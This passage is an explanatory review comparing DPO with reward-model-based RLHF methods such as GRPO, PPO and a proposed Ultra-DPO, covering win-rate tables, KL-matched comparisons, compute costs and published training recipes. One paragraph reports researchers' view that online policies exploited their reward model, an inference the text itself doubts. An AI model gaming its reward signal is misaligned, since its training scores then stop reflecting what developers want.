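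Some reward models with high benchmark scores trained poor policies, usually because the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, as when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained a Tülu policy. The same reward models could still be good at choosing the best of 16 finished responses. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on that task. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model but apply it to their own model.

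### DPO and RLHF at the same KL divergence

Comparing two finished policies can mislead if one has moved much further from the reference policy. In *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026), He, Guo and colleagues avoided this by plotting results against KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, and with GRPO using a reward model fitted to the same data. GPT-5.2 compared each policy's responses with those of the SFT model.

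As the DPO policy moved further from the reference model, it ordered held-out pairs more accurately, but its win rate peaked and then fell. Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a much smaller model. The GRPO policy's reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. At small KL divergences, before DPO's win rate began to fall, it was higher than GRPO's.

He and colleagues suggest that DPO does better near the reference policy because it learns directly from human labels, while RLHF learns from a reward model's approximation of them. They suggest that DPO loses this advantage further away because its fixed pairs no longer resemble the policy's outputs. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out over-optimisation in RLHF, since the GRPO runs may have stopped before it set in.

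DPO's decline also matters less if the developer chooses beta well. In the run that He and colleagues used to measure cost, DPO peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. The next table gives results after tuning. The figures are win rates over the SFT model, except in the Skywork column, which gives average scores from a separate reward model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty in these runs.

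| Method | HH-RLHF, GPT-5.2 | HH-RLHF, Skywork score | AlpacaEval 2 questions, length-controlled | HelpSteer3, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 7.5 | 69.3% | not reported |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% | not reported |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% | 62.6% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 9.0 | 68.5% | not reported |
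| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.4 | 77.9% | 69.3% |

The AlpacaEval policies were trained on UltraFeedback, and the HelpSteer3 policies started from a Llama 3.1 8B model. Whether DPO or GRPO scores higher depends on the data and the judge. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, DPO scored higher on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3, and GRPO scored higher on the AlpacaEval questions. With the Skywork reward model as the judge, GRPO scored higher on HH-RLHF. IPO, which also trains on fixed pairs, came within a point of GRPO on AlpacaEval and beat it in the other three columns. DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF varied the least, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs, compared with 1.9 for GRPO and 3.0 for PPO.

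Online DPO was no better than offline DPO on HH-RLHF according to GPT-5.2, although fresh sampling had clearly helped DPO in the earlier Qwen2 7B trial. One likely reason is that the earlier trial used a much larger model as judge. The HH-RLHF trial used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the human pairs, and its errors may have cancelled out the benefit of fresh responses.

As KL grew, all the online methods eventually ordered fewer than half of the held-out human preference pairs correctly. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies were exploiting the reward model. That inference is doubtful, because Tang and colleagues' online policies also ordered fewer than half correctly and still wrote better responses than the offline ones.

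The same runs give a rare comparison of cost on identical hardware, leaving out the SFT stage that all the methods share.

| Method | Reward model, GPU-hours | Policy, GPU-hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| GRPO | 12.5 | 18.1 | 30.6 |
| PPO | 12.5 | 45.6 | 58.1 |

GRPO's policy training took no longer than DPO's, probably because responses were limited to 256 tokens. Generation would take a larger share of the time with longer responses. A developer who already has a suitable reward model would also not need to train one.

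He and colleagues propose Ultra-DPO, which combines the two approaches. It keeps the DPO loss on human pairs and adds a small reinforcement-learning term on fresh responses, using the policy's own implicit reward instead of a reward model. The added term amplifies whatever the policy has already learned. If the policy had just sampled the four Moon responses, their average implicit reward would be 0.15, with A 0.05 above the average and B 0.35 above. The added term would therefore push B up seven times as hard as A and reinforce the policy's one mistake, which the DPO loss on human pairs would have to correct.

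The results therefore depend heavily on the term's weight. A weight of 0.03 gave the best result. At 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. The team also searched up to 100 combinations of settings for Ultra-DPO, compared with 24 for DPO and 15 for GRPO and PPO, so part of Ultra-DPO's lead may come from extra tuning.

### The starting checkpoint and new domains

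In a trial published in July 2026, the ranking of the methods changed with the model and the starting checkpoint. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, were mainly testing a way to learn rewards from example responses, but they ran DPO and GRPO as baselines. They had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 responses to HH-RLHF prompts, half for adults and half for children. For DPO, they used these as the preferred responses and saved responses from a Qwen model as the rejected ones. For GRPO, the reward was the average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is a general language model rather than a reward model fitted to preferences.

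Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each result with the original instruction-tuned model, in both orders. The win rates exclude ties.

| Starting point | Before DPO or GRPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 50% by definition | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| The same model after SFT | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 50% by definition | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| The same model after SFT | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

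DPO beat GRPO only with the Qwen model that had already learned to imitate GPT-5.1's responses. GRPO made that model worse than it had been after SFT. The reward measured only general helpfulness and harmlessness, so optimising it may have made the model lose some of what it had learned about writing for each audience.

The DPO runs that started from the instruction-tuned models seem to have changed them little. With Gemma, 507 of 800 comparisons were ties. DPO made only 250 updates, at a fairly high beta of 0.5, while GRPO made 1,250. The Gemma runs were also at a disadvantage because their rejected responses came from Qwen, so neither response in a pair was Gemma's own. Like the SafeRLHF results, the trial therefore supports running SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, but it doesn't show how well DPO would have done with more training and better-matched pairs.

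The choice of data also mattered more than the method when policies were used outside their training domain. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. In one task, they trained the policies on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then used GPT-5-nano to judge the policies' summaries of news articles against reference summaries.

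The news summaries improved most when training used summaries written by a larger model and treated them as preferred to the original references. Plain SFT on these summaries gave Llama a win rate of 83.4%, the highest of any method. For Olmo, using such pairs raised DPO to 72.3%, above every method trained without them. However, the policies came to produce much the same kind of answer each time. On a sample of answers from another task, the judge agreed with human annotators 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (69 to 77%).

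### Developers' published recipes

Developers have not settled on one method. Xu and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models that used DPO. Several recipes from 2025 combine the approaches. Meta applied light DPO to Llama 4 after online reinforcement learning, while the Olmo 3 developers ran DPO first. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 relied on reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for more general requests.

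A recipe of this kind records what a developer chose, but it is weak evidence about the alternative unless the developer tried both. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports trying both on a small model specialised in statistics. Its developers began with GRPO, varying the mix of statistics and school mathematics problems and the size of the small added matrices they trained. The results were very sensitive to these choices, and gains on one test often came with losses on another, so they switched to DPO. Sun and van der Schaar's survey describes much the same trade-off, with DPO simpler and usually more stable, while RLHF with PPO can do better after careful tuning. A team that can do only a few training runs therefore has more reason to choose DPO than the best published PPO scores suggest.
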